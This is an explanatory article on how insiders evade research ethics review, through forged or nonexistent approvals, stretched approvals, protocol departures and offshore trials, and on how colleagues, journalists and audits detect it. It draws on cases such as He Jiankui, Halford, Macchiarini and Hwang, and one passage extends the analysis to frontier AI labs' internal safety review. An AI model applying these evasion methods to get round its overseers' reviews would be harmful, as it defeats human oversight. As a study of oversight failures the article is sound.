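# How insiders evade institutional research review, and how evasion is detected

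## What is research review, and what counts as evading it?

Research review is a check that an institution requires before a piece of research starts, carried out by people who can refuse the research or set conditions on it. Universities, hospitals and companies all run such checks. The best-documented kind covers research on people and is done by an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB). Some researchers evade review by forging an approval, never applying, or doing something other than what the committee approved.

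Modern research review came out of scandals. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men in a study at Tuskegee to record the course of syphilis, and it did not offer the infected men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health money for research on people to set up review boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The main international standard is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last revised in October 2024. The current version requires a committee to approve any medical research on people before it starts.

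### From application to final report

American rules set out the procedure in the most detail. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), which researchers call the Common Rule, applies to research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates.

A researcher first writes a protocol, a plan of what the study will do, to whom and why. The researcher sends it to the committee with the consent form that participants will sign and any recruitment advertisements. The level of scrutiny depends on the risk. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt, and federal guidance advises institutions not to let researchers decide alone whether their own studies qualify. Many studies that pose no more risk than daily life or a routine medical examination can be reviewed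 by a single experienced committee member, who may approve a study but not reject it. The full committee meets to review riskier studies.

That committee must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Anyone with a conflicting interest in a project must stay out of its review. Members ask whether the study keeps risks as low as it can, whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, whether participants are chosen fairly, and whether they will understand what they are agreeing to. A majority of those present can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. If they refuse, they must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. Senior officials of the institution may block a study the committee has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused.

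The terms of approval require the researcher to follow the protocol and to get approval for any amendment before acting on it, except to remove an immediate danger to a participant. The committee reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, a step called continuing review, until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. It can send someone to observe the research, and it can suspend or end its approval if the researcher breaks the terms or if participants come to unexpected serious harm. Under the Helsinki declaration, the researcher must also give the committee a final report.

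Many institutions have separate committees for animal experiments and for work with dangerous microbes or engineered genetic material. These committees follow much the same pattern of application, approval and amendment.

A trial register is a public database of clinical trials, which are studies that assign people to treatments and measure the effect on their health. Its dated entries let outsiders compare what researchers planned with what they later published, but a register does not approve trials. The World Medical Association wants every study on people registered before the first participant joins. ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, listed more than 21,000 studies that were recruiting in the United States in October 2022. Researchers or their sponsors write the entries themselves, however, so a trial they don't register is missing from the register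 too.

### The committee sees what researchers send

Research review starts with an application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a committee's records consist of the proposals it reviewed, later progress and injury reports, its minutes and its letters. If a researcher never applies, the committee has no record of the study. A chair who searched the records for unapproved studies would therefore find none, just as if every researcher had complied.

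The classic account of this weakness is *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its inspectors spoke to representatives of about 75 committees and visited six at large academic medical centres. They described a process "rooted in trust", in which committees did their continuing review almost entirely on paper, rarely visited research sites, and relied on researchers to notice when a change called for an amendment. Committees had little time to do more. At the centres the inspectors visited, a typical meeting lasted about two and a half hours and covered, on average, 18 new applications, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm to participants, which left less than two minutes for each item.

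Several committee officials told the inspectors that they worried about "protocol creep", in which the number of participants or the dose of a drug gradually exceeds what the committee approved. The inspectors' office had already found cause for concern at 11 of the 20 sites it visited in an earlier study of four experimental medical devices. One team had implanted a device in three times the approved number of people. Another project continued for six weeks after its committee had suspended it.

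Studies that never reached a committee are harder to count. The ethics committee at the University of California at San Diego tried by running a computer search of the scientific literature, which identified 132 recent publications by the university's researchers. Thirteen of them, about one in ten, had no record of submission to the committee, according to a companion report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, also titled *Institutional Review Boards* (1998). The university counselled the researchers concerned. The figure comes from one campus in the 1990s and does not separate researchers who evaded the committee from those who did not know they had to apply. The committee could not have found these studies from its own files, and a literature search misses unpublished work.

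Many committee members defend the reliance on trust. One told the inspectors, "we are not watchdogs", and others feared that they would lose researchers' cooperation if they policed them. The inspectors partly agreed and called trust a strength of the system. The argument is sound for the large majority who mean to comply, since researchers who see the committee as an ally will ask it for advice, but trust does not stop someone who has decided not to apply for review.

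The rules have changed little since. The Common Rule requires each committee to have a procedure for deciding which projects need checking through "sources other than the investigators", but the check concerns changes since the last review, so it covers only projects the committee already knows about. Federal inspectors examine whether committees follow the rules when they review research, and GAO found that they visit relatively few of the roughly 2,300 US committees. The problem also exists outside the United States. *Research site monitoring for compliance with ethics regulatory standards*, a review of experience in Uganda, concludes that committees there cannot rely solely on what researchers report.

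### What counts as evasion

Evasion, or bypass, means knowingly doing research or making a change that requires review, either without valid approval or outside the approval's terms. It is done by insiders, people such as researchers, engineers and executives who have legitimate access to the institution's people, equipment or systems. For example, a surgeon who wants to try an unapproved operation already has access to patients and an operating theatre.

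Unreviewed research is not evasion if no rule required a review. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* describes a gap in American law, under which a study needs no review if it has no federal money, takes place outside an academic institution and does not concern a product that the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency regulates.

The definition also excludes honest error, because it requires that a person act "knowingly", which is usually the hardest element to prove. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* reports interviews with eleven young companies that look for signs of illness in people's voices. Two had sought no ethics review of their own. The founder of one was simply unfamiliar with the process. The other company reasoned that its team members at academic institutions "do not require that information". That might be a sincere misreading of the rules or a convenient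 one, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

In *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications*, Frank, Bik and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale in papers from the IHU Méditerranée Infection, a large biomedical research institute in Marseille. They obtained the cited approval documents for 374 papers, and at least 304 of those papers described collecting samples that the documents did not cover. One approval, for growing bacteria from stool samples that a laboratory already held, was cited in 258 papers, some of which reported taking blood, urine or breast milk.

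The comparison can show that a paper doesn't match its approval, but not what each author knew. Frank and colleagues attribute a small subset of cases to unintentional error, and they dropped 18 papers from their list after journal editors had cleared up the concerns. Clerical error could easily explain one wrong approval number, but it is a poor explanation for hundreds. A mistaken view of the law could still explain many of them. In one exchange with a journal, for example, a representative of the affiliated university argued that collecting lice from people's bodies was not research on people, but the editors did not accept this.

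Weak review is a separate problem from evasion. In 2009 GAO investigators invented a medical device and sent a protocol for it to three commercial review boards, one of which approved it. Ordinary committees have lapses too. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites observations of 104 reviews at ten large American medical institutions, in half of which the members never compared the study's risks with its benefits. A researcher who sends an honest application to a careless committee, and then does what it approved, has been through review, and the fault lies with the committee.

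The Marseille case shows that weak review and evasion can be hard to tell apart. French government inspectors found that the institute's ethics committee consisted of six people who were close to the institute or had an interest in its research, and that the form it worked from did not set out the study protocol. Those flaws alone make the review weak. But French law requires an independent regional committee to approve studies that take samples or give treatments beyond a patient's normal care, so the local committee could not validly approve such a study, however carefully its members read the file. A researcher who knew this and went ahead with only the local committee's approval would have evaded review.

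Someone can commit research misconduct without evading review, for example by inventing data in an approved study. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024) defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and a finding requires proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The definition leaves the ethical treatment of human and animal subjects to other rules, so someone who evades review by running an unapproved study but reports real results may not have committed misconduct in this legal sense.

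Evasion and fabrication often occur together, probably because each can lead to the other. Most scientific journals ask anyone reporting a study on people to describe its ethical oversight or explain why there was none. An author who never applied for review must either admit it or publish a false claim of approval. Someone who invents patients has no real study to put before a committee, and applying would create a trail of progress reports and consent forms that somebody might ask to see.

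Some of the overlap probably comes from how investigators work. Once they learn that a study had no approval, they ask for the raw data, and once they doubt the data, they ask for the approval. The known cases may therefore overstate how often the two problems coincide. The concerns in Marseille were mostly about approvals alone. Even there, French regulators reported that the institute had given them a version of one approval that left out a condition in the original. That condition required an independent committee to agree to the study.

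### First signal and confirmation

Suppose a hospital pharmacist notices a ward ordering an unusual drug under a study code she has never seen. She rings the ethics committee's office, which cannot find the code. Four months later, a university inquiry reports that a consultant has been running a trial without approval.

The pharmacist's observation in this invented case is the first signal, meaning the observation or report that first made someone outside the evasion suspect it. The inquiry's finding is the confirmation, which later established that approval was missing or invalid. The detection route is the kind of source the first signal came from, such as a colleague (as here), a journal reader, an audit or a journalist. Official reports focus on the confirmation, which is the official body's own work, and may mention the first signal only briefly or not at all. Anyone who sorted cases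 by who confirmed them would therefore wrongly conclude that formal inquiries detect nearly every case, and would overlook first signals like the pharmacist's.

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have their own procedure with the same basic structure, called internal safety review, for deciding whether a model, an experiment or a change may go ahead. A team describes what it wants to do, and reviewers approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. The team should go back to them with any significant later change. Like an ethics committee, these reviewers depend heavily on being told about the work, and an engineer who already has access to the models and computing power may be able to start without telling them. A hospital director cannot lawfully approve a study that falls under the Common Rule once the ethics committee has refused it, but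 a lab's executives, who are also insiders, may be able to rewrite or overrule the company's own procedure.

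## How have researchers got around review?

Known evasions take seven main forms. In each, the researcher relies on someone accepting a document, a label or an omission without checking it.

The boldest method is to forge an approval letter, which works as long as no recipient contacts the committee that supposedly signed it. Claiming a nonexistent approval takes less effort, since the researcher only has to write one sentence in a paper and hope the journal doesn't ask for the letter. The German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt published dozens of papers this way.

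Using one approval to cover other studies is harder to catch, because the approval is real and the committee will confirm it. The mismatch shows only when someone compares the approved application with the paper, as Frank and colleagues did with the Marseille institute's publications. Researchers can also obtain a genuine approval and then depart from the protocol. They might enrol people the committee excluded or skip a safety test it required, and rely on nobody comparing the protocol with the patients' records.

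Some researchers never apply for review, and rely on laboratory staff, participants and others who see the work not to ask whether anyone approved it. Others describe their work as something that doesn't need review. For example, a doctor may describe an experiment as treatment, or a professor may describe it as an outside company's work, and colleagues rarely have a reason to question the description.

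Researchers can evade review by moving the work to another site or country. A university researcher who runs a trial abroad normally gets approval either at home or from a committee in the host country, according to *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*. Officials in each place can therefore assume that those in the other have handled the review.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

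On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced on YouTube the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. (His family name is He.) He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist the virus.

Such changes pass to later generations, and Chinese guidelines of 2003 ruled out implanting an edited embryo in a woman. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guidelines were not binding. Even so, an honest application had almost no chance of approval. A committee that followed the guidelines would have had to refuse, and it would also have asked what the children stood to gain. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not, and doctors can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the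 father's sperm before fertilisation, which He Jiankui's team did.

The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) summarises the preliminary findings of the official investigation in Guangdong. He Jiankui began assembling a team in June 2016 and financed the project himself. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he forged ethics documents with others' help and recruited eight couples. Two of the women became pregnant, one couple dropped out, and the other five did not conceive. The second pregnancy produced a third baby in 2019.

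The approval document for He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment bore the name of the Shenzhen Harmonicare Women's and Children's Hospital. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, He Jiankui wrote in a manuscript that the hospital's committee had approved the study in March 2017 and that its director received constant updates. The clinical work took place elsewhere. Marchione (2018), in the Associated Press report *First gene-edited babies claimed in China*, noted that Harmonicare was not among the four hospitals that, by his account, provided embryos for the research or the pregnancy attempts. A doctor at one of those four hospitals who wanted to check the approval would have had to ask a different institution.

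The team also had to get past fertility clinics, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. It had healthy people take the blood tests in place of the volunteers, which worked because the clinics did not confirm whose blood they had.

Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years* reports, citing the state news agency Xinhua, that some of the doctors who implanted the gene-edited embryos did not know they had been edited. He Jiankui and Michael Deem, an American professor who worked with him, told the Associated Press that they had withheld information from some hospital staff to protect participants' privacy. This is plausible, because people in China who have HIV can lose their jobs if others find out. But the secrecy also hid the project from the people best placed to object to it.

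The couples, recruited through an AIDS advocacy group in Beijing, were unlikely to object because the project offered them free fertility treatment that the rules would otherwise have denied them. Their consent forms described an "AIDS vaccine development" programme. He Jiankui maintained that he had personally explained the goals and the risks. The court that tried him found he had concealed the true nature of the procedure from both the couples and the doctors, according to newspaper reports collected in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*.

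Private money removed one more check, because a research funder would normally have asked to see the approval.

On 8 November 2018, some 20 months after recruitment began, He Jiankui entered the study in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry. On 25 November, MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) revealed the project, citing documents on the register that described a plan to edit embryos before transferring them to the womb. Data filed with the entry included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, so the work had gone beyond planning. He Jiankui declined to comment when the magazine telephoned, and his video appeared the same day.

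The first public signal was a register entry that He Jiankui had supplied himself and that a journalist read closely. He was about to go public anyway. He had let the Associated Press into his laboratory in October, hired an American public-relations specialist and commissioned an opinion poll on gene editing, and a world summit on the subject was to open in Hong Kong on 27 November. The magazine's report probably brought the news forward by only a few days. A researcher who wanted to stay hidden would have left the study off the register. Some outsiders, including scientists he had confided in, had known for longer, but none raised a public alarm.

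The forgery came to light after Harmonicare came under scrutiny. By 27 November the hospital had denied any part in the research and reported the document to the police. According to China Daily, its general manager said that every member of the ethics committee denied signing the approval, although the signatures looked like theirs. The hospital's parent company said in a statement carried by SABC News that the committee had not met on the matter.

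Before the story broke, however, Lin Zhitong, the Harmonicare administrator who headed the ethics panel, had told the Associated Press, "We think this is ethical." The remark suggests that someone at the hospital already knew of the project, even if the committee never met. If so, anyone who called the hospital in 2017 to check might have been reassured. Calling Shenzhen's medical ethics authorities would have been a better test, because they had never received an application.

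Guangdong's investigators announced on 21 January 2019 that they had found forgery, and the university dismissed He Jiankui the same day. On 30 December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 (Zhang, 2019, *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*). Two colleagues also received prison sentences, one of them suspended.

The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because none had a doctor's licence. The ethics rules they had broken would have been hard to enforce. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* describes them as departmental rules and guidance with little legal force and no adequate penalties. A licensed doctor who forged the same approval might have been much harder to prosecute at the time.

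### William Halford's herpes vaccine

William Halford, an associate professor of microbiology at the Southern Illinois University (SIU) School of Medicine in Springfield, injected people with an experimental genital herpes vaccine for years without asking the university's ethics committee. The vaccine was a live, weakened form of the virus. Halford had a federal grant in 2009 and 2010 to develop such a vaccine in animals, and SIU's animal research committee oversaw that work.

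In 2011 Halford learned that he had cancer and began testing the vaccine on himself. He later wrote that he had been unlikely to live long enough to bring a vaccine to trials "by the traditional route", according to Illinois Times, a local newspaper.

Between 2011 and 2014 Halford apparently injected at least 15 other people, according to a September 2022 letter to SIU from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the federal rules. Halford was not a physician, and SIU's investigators found no sign that a physician had taken part. An email he sent to one participant in February 2012 leaves little doubt that he acted knowingly. He wrote that "all this research conflicts with the laws" on human experiments and asked for strict confidentiality. He justified himself by calling the FDA's system "a hopelessly broken quagmire" for human vaccines.

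Halford gave some of the injections in hotel rooms. KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S* reconstructed them from the emails of seven participants and interviews with one. In the summer and autumn of 2013, he injected at least eight people with herpes, on four occasions, at a Holiday Inn Express and a Crowne Plaza about 15 minutes' drive from his laboratory. He varied the doses, and estimated that one group in September received 30 to 40 times as much as people had in August. He obtained no written consent. He refused participants' money, telling them that taking it would get him into more trouble if he were caught.

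In 2015 Halford co-founded the company Rational Vaccines, and SIU licensed two patents to it. He then sought federal funding and an ethics committee for a human trial but got neither, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. He went ahead without them, giving the vaccine to 20 people in a house on the Caribbean island of St Kitts between April and August 2016. Most were Americans who flew in for each round of injections.

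St Kitts had an ethics committee that should have vetted the trial. Scientific American's *Offshore Herpes Vaccine Trial under Investigation* reported the government's statement that nobody had approached its cabinet, health ministry or medical board. Halford's business partner, Agustín Fernández, said Halford had told him he had spoken to the local authorities, but Fernández did not know whom Halford had spoken to or how the vaccine had reached the island.

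Many people in Illinois could have noticed what Halford was doing. He wrote to participants from his university email account, called them on a university phone and mentioned a graduate student who was helping with the work. He kept doses of the vaccine in his university freezer. Colleagues who saw them had an innocent explanation, because they knew he was testing a herpes vaccine on mice and guinea pigs.

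The participants knew the most but had little wish to report Halford. He found many of them through online groups for people with herpes, and some were desperate for a cure. One woman who had three injections in 2013 still says he "did a wonderful thing". A man from Texas developed a burning rash and a blister after his second injection. He told Halford, but complained to the FDA only after Halford had died.

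University officials say they first learned of the St Kitts trial on 13 October 2016, when Halford himself presented it at an SIU technology fair in Chicago. They treated it as the company's affair, and the following April the university publicised a large investment in Halford's vaccine. When he tried to publish the results, a journal's reviewers raised concerns about the lack of safety measures and the journal rejected the paper, but nothing suggests that anyone there alerted SIU or a regulator. SIU opened an inquiry in August 2017, more than a month after KFF Health News began asking about his methods.

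The earlier injections came to light in a different way, when two people reported them. On 31 July 2017, about a month after Halford's death, the chief executive of Rational Vaccines and a former SIU colleague of Halford's asked to meet the chair of the ethics committee. They told him that Halford had injected himself and others before the St Kitts trial. By then a reporter was asking questions and Halford could no longer be punished, and either fact may have made it easier to come forward. The federal office learned of the St Kitts trial on 1 September, also from a reporter's inquiry.

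The ethics committee went through Halford's computers and notebooks and found many messages to participants, but no protocol and no consent forms. On 11 October 2017, only about ten weeks after the inquiry began, it concluded that he had wilfully experimented on people without its approval. SIU reported this to federal regulators five days later but did not tell the public, who learned of it from KFF Health News' *University Was Tipped Off To Possible Unauthorized Trials Of Herpes Vaccine*.

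The university has disputed how far it was responsible. It called the St Kitts trial an "outside activity", and SIU School of Medicine (2018) said in a statement that Halford had not needed to bring the trial to its committee. The published text still has a drafter's query, "accurate?", in brackets after that sentence. The query was fair, because SIU had promised the government that it would apply the federal rules to all its research on people, whoever paid for it.

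In 2018, SIU's lawyers argued that even the experiments of 2011 to 2014 fell outside Halford's job, because he had acted alone and in secret. By that reasoning, an employer is less responsible for a researcher's experiments if he hides them well. The federal office did not fully accept the argument, but it doubted that it could prove SIU responsible and closed the case in 2022 without sanctions. The FDA had opened a criminal investigation, which led to no charges.

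One of the university's lawyers also told regulators that a repeat would be "difficult, if not impossible" to prevent, since Halford had deliberately hidden his actions. That is true of a committee that waits for applications, but it is less convincing for a university that heard about an unreviewed trial from Halford himself and let ten months pass. SIU did set up a confidential hotline, which would give worried graduate students a way to report concerns. It also expanded its ethics training, though this would not have stopped Halford, who knew the rules and broke them.

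### Mani Pavuluri's lithium study

Mani Pavuluri, a child psychiatrist at the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC), had ethics approval and a federal grant for a study that ran from 2009 to 2013. It used brain scans to see how lithium, a powerful psychiatric drug, affected adolescents with bipolar disorder. She enrolled about 100 young people with the disorder, according to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, and compared them with 132 healthy children who took no medication.

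ProPublica reported that Pavuluri enrolled children younger than 10, although the study was supposed to include only 13- to 16-year-olds. The FDA had not approved lithium for anyone under 12. ProPublica also found that she put her two sons in the healthy group, against the university's rules. Retraction Watch (2016), which follows withdrawn papers, obtained a letter that UIC later sent to families about three of her studies. UIC wrote that researchers had enrolled ineligible patients, failed to tell families about risks and skipped tests meant to make lithium safer.

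The university knew about Pavuluri's study, unlike Halford's. Anyone who compared the participants' dates of birth with the protocol would have seen that some were too young. Parents could not easily have spotted the problem, because the consent forms had serious omissions. The ethics committee had missed those omissions and improperly fast-tracked its approval of the trial, according to university documents that ProPublica obtained. This weak initial review made it easier for Pavuluri to depart from the protocol later.

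The university first learned of a problem in 2013, when Pavuluri reported that a participant had been hospitalized. She denied that lithium was the cause. The university halted three of her studies, began a misconduct investigation and in 2014 wrote to about 350 families. Researchers running an approved study must report serious harm, and in this case one report led investigators to many other violations. No committee oversaw Halford's experiment, so there was none to receive a report about the Texan's rash.

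UIC's investigation confirmed the misconduct. Retraction Watch's *Child psychiatrist’s research was suspended “indefinitely” following probe* (2018) reports that, according to a 2015 retraction notice for one of Pavuluri's papers, the evidence supported the allegations against her. Retraction Watch's *Child psychiatrist flagged for misconduct loses two more papers* (2016) reports that two more were retracted, with notices stating that she had "intentionally and knowingly" misrepresented the children's medication history. The public evidence that she knowingly broke the age limit is less direct, because those words concern what she published, though the head of a study could hardly be unaware of its age limit.

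In late 2017, four years after the hospital admission, the study's funder, the National Institute of Mental Health, found "serious and continuing noncompliance" with the rules that protect participants. It concluded that Pavuluri had increased the risk to the children and made the results scientifically meaningless, and it demanded back the whole $3.1 million grant, according to ProPublica. UIC repaid the money that December. The public learned of the refund the following April, after someone tipped off a ProPublica reporter, according to WTTW News, a Chicago broadcaster.

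UIC publicly called the case an isolated event and cited a July 2014 audit by three federal health agencies that found no systemic laxity in its research oversight. But the university had also admitted to federal officials that it missed several warning signs in the lithium trial. These statements may both be accurate, since a sound system can fail in a single case. The admission is better evidence of whether the committee could have stopped Pavuluri sooner, because it concerns her trial specifically.

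## When do colleagues and collaborators speak up?

An ethics committee reads the research plan, but colleagues in the operating theatre and laboratory see which patients a surgeon chooses, what is in the freezer and how people fare afterwards. The limited evidence, mostly from case studies, suggests that these colleagues are the most likely to bring misconduct to light (Horbach, Breit and colleagues, 2020, *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*).

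Colleagues seldom see the approval. A nurse watching an unapproved experiment sees the same injections she would see in an approved one. She will usually assume that someone senior dealt with the paperwork, and asking to see it may sound like an accusation. Even if she learns that no approval exists, she may not know whether the rules required one, especially if the doctor in charge calls the work treatment.

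Even a witness who is sure may stay silent, because the person she suspects may write her references, pay her from a grant or decide whether her name goes on a paper. "There is no going against my boss," one doctoral student told Horbach and colleagues, adding that the university had always covered for the boss, even when there were lawsuits. Witnesses also have less selfish reasons for silence. De Peuter and Storms (2021), in *Whistleblowing in Science*, list the fear of accusing an innocent person, sympathy for a colleague, and worry about bystanders. At the University of Wisconsin, a laboratory closed because its head had falsified data, and three graduate students abandoned their research after a combined 16 years of work.

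### Paolo Macchiarini's synthetic windpipes

In 2010 the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, recruited Paolo Macchiarini as a visiting professor, and Karolinska University Hospital employed him part-time as a surgeon. In 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients the first synthetic windpipes ever implanted in people. The windpipes were plastic, coated with cells from the patients' own bone marrow, and he said they would grow into living tissue. Nobody had tested his combination of plastic, cells and growth-stimulating drugs in whole animals, according to Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), the summary of an inquiry that the physician Kjell Asplund led for the hospital.

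The first patient died after 30 months of worsening complications, and the second died four months after his operation. The third, a 22-year-old woman, needed staff to clear her airway every four hours. She died in 2017.

Macchiarini did not apply for ethics review. He presented the operations as a last resort for dying patients, and the hospital held that such treatment needed no research approval. Region Stockholm's inquiry rejected this, finding that none of the three patients had faced an immediate threat to life, that the operations were research, and that a review board would very probably have refused them. *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016) found that the university had itself cited the operations as research successes when it evaluated its use of research funding. It is harder to say how clearly Macchiarini understood that he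 needed approval, because contacts with the authorities that issue permits were informal and mostly by telephone.

Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, a young heart and chest surgeon, watched the first operation and closed the wound. He then agreed to co-author the paper about it, and wrote a one-month follow-up from medical records that described a patient doing fairly well. According to *A Star Surgeon Left a Trail of Dead Patients*, an essay that gives the whistleblowers' side, Macchiarini made everyone believe he had an exemption for the surgery. Each member of the large team knew only their own speciality. Another doctor, Oscar Simonson, had seen evidence that the method failed. According to the Swedish doctors' magazine Sjukhusläkaren, he implanted synthetic windpipes in rats for Macchiarini's group, reported that they became infected and blocked, and then lost his place on the project.

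In the autumn of 2013 the first patient came back to the hospital with complications like the young woman's. Grinnemo, Simonson and two other doctors caring for her, Matthias Corbascio and Thomas Fux, asked the patients' relatives for permission to read the medical records. The records contradicted Macchiarini's published papers. The doctors had first suspected false results, and only learned that the ethics approval was missing when they looked further.

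Their open letter in the magazine Sjukhusläkaren, *Anmälarnas egna ord om KI:s agerande* ("The complainants' own words on Karolinska's actions"), gives the dates. Grinnemo warned the university's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, in person on 21 February 2014. The doctors then tried at least nine more times to get an investigation, including in an April email titled "Time to act". On 29 July they told Hamsten that the operations had no ethics approval. On 14 August he instructed them to put any suspicion of fraud in writing, and they did so four days later.

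Karolinska Institutet appointed an outside reviewer on 25 November 2014, nine months after Grinnemo's warning and one day after the New York Times reported the complaint. That summer another young patient had received a synthetic windpipe in Krasnodar, Russia, where Macchiarini kept operating after the Stockholm hospital stopped him in 2013. The university's official timeline, *The Macchiarini case*, dates the four doctors' first report to June and leaves out the February warning, which makes the delay appear to be about five months.

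An outsider, Pierre Delaere, a professor in Leuven, Belgium, had warned the university even earlier. In September 2011, two months before the second patient's operation, he wrote that the method did not work and that earlier patients had died.

The outside reviewer concluded in May 2015 that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Hamsten overruled him in August and cleared Macchiarini. The university changed course only after Swedish television broadcast a documentary in January 2016. Hamsten resigned in February and the university dismissed Macchiarini in March, 25 months after Grinnemo's first warning. In June 2023 an appeal court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for aggravated assault on the three patients. Some of the scientific record is still uncorrected. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers* (2026) reports that the publisher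 Elsevier said in August 2026 it would "soon" begin investigating two of his papers, more than a year after two critics asked it to retract them.

The four doctors suffered badly for speaking up. *How the Karolinska protected Paolo Macchiarini* (Elliott, 2024) describes how the institution reported them to the police for violating patients' privacy, although they had removed the patients' names. Corbascio had obtained ethics permission to read the records because he expected "they were going to try to fire us". The police found no wrongdoing. The hospital threatened all four with formal warnings, the last step before dismissal, and withdrew the threat in February 2015. Simonson lost the offer of a residency, and Grinnemo said in 2018 that he had not won a single research grant since the affair began. Much of this comes from the doctors themselves, but Asplund, in his inquiry, also thought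 that the early focus on their access to records could look like "a repressive measure towards employees who point out improprieties".

The university had reopened the case in February 2016. In June 2018 its new president found seven authors responsible for misconduct and confirmed that the research had lacked ethics approval. One of the seven was Grinnemo, who had withdrawn his name from the paper and lobbied for its retraction. The president reasoned that an author cannot escape responsibility for a study by reporting it, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018). The principle is defensible, since otherwise any guilty co-author could gain immunity by reporting first. But co-authors are often the people who know most, and the decision gives them a strong reason to keep quiet.

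### Hwang Woo-suk's egg donors

Hwang Woo-suk, a professor at Seoul National University, became a national hero in South Korea when he reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had cloned human embryos and made stem cells from them. Clay writes in *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005* that an ethics committee had approved the work, which used human eggs, and that Hwang said every donor was an unpaid volunteer.

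In 2004 a doctoral student on Hwang's team told the journal *Nature* that she and another woman in the laboratory had donated eggs. This was serious because a junior researcher can hardly refuse a request from the professor who controls her career. The student then changed her story and blamed her poor English, according to BioEdge's *Were Korean egg donors public-spirited or press-ganged?*. Hwang denied the donations that May.

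The next person to come forward, Ryu Young-joon, had been a key figure in Hwang's laboratory for several years but no longer worked for him. Ryu took his concerns to *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the television network MBC. Its producers knew little about stem cells and spent months investigating. In November 2005 they broadcast a report that Hwang had used eggs from his own researchers. On 24 November, about 18 months after his denial, Hwang admitted that two junior scientists had donated eggs in 2002 and 2003 and that he had known this when he denied it, according to The Scientist's *Hwang admits ethics lapses*.

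The public blamed the people who had exposed Hwang. MBC received more than 500,000 angry emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*. Other journalists reported that the producers had used hidden cameras and threatened Hwang's former aides with prosecution. MBC apologised, suspended two producers for a month without pay and took the programme off the air. It returned in January 2006 with claims that Hwang's team had used more than 1,600 eggs from 86 donors and that Hwang had pressed a junior researcher to donate by offering her authorship of a paper, according to The Korea Times' *Hwang Forced Researcher to Donate Eggs* (2006). That year Hwang admitted many of his results were fabricated.

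The Scientist's *Human embryo cloning, stem cell research--and journalism--in Korea* argues that television reporters acting on a tip exposed Hwang after journals, regulators and ethics committees had failed to. This is broadly right, though Nature's journalists had the essential fact in 2004 but lacked a witness who could safely stand by it.

Ryu did not speak publicly about his role for eight years. When he did, in December 2013, he received both support and abuse, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. He told Lee (2014), an Associated Press reporter, that the consequences still weighed on him but that he did not regret his decision. Kang (2023) reported in *Whistleblower recalls price paid for revealing Hwang Woo-suk's scientific misconduct* that he was preparing for another fight with Hwang.

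### The melanoma vaccine trial in Tulsa

Cherlyn Mathias, a nurse, coordinated a melanoma vaccine trial at the University of Oklahoma's medical school in Tulsa. Michael McGee, the vice-chairman of surgery, had developed the vaccine and led the trial. In July 1999, Mathias became concerned about how the team monitored the vaccine at distant sites. She told the local broadcaster News On 6 that the team had shipped doses across state lines without keeping them at the proper temperature, sent some patients home with doses in ice coolers, and let a few inject themselves without proper monitoring for reactions.

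The university halted the trial in March 2000 after an independent audit found many safety and regulatory problems. But patients heard that the researchers had run out of vaccine, according to News On 6's *Research participant doesn't want OU project to end* (2000). Local officials had stopped the injections without telling recipients that they might have been at risk.

Mathias agonised over whether to go to the government and asked her parish priest for advice. She told The Scientist that he asked what was the worst that could happen, and she listed losing her job, her nursing licence and her home, and going bankrupt. When he asked what would happen if she kept quiet, she said, "I can't live with myself." A week later she sent a file titled "Allegations of Misconduct" to the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that later examined William Halford's herpes vaccine experiments.

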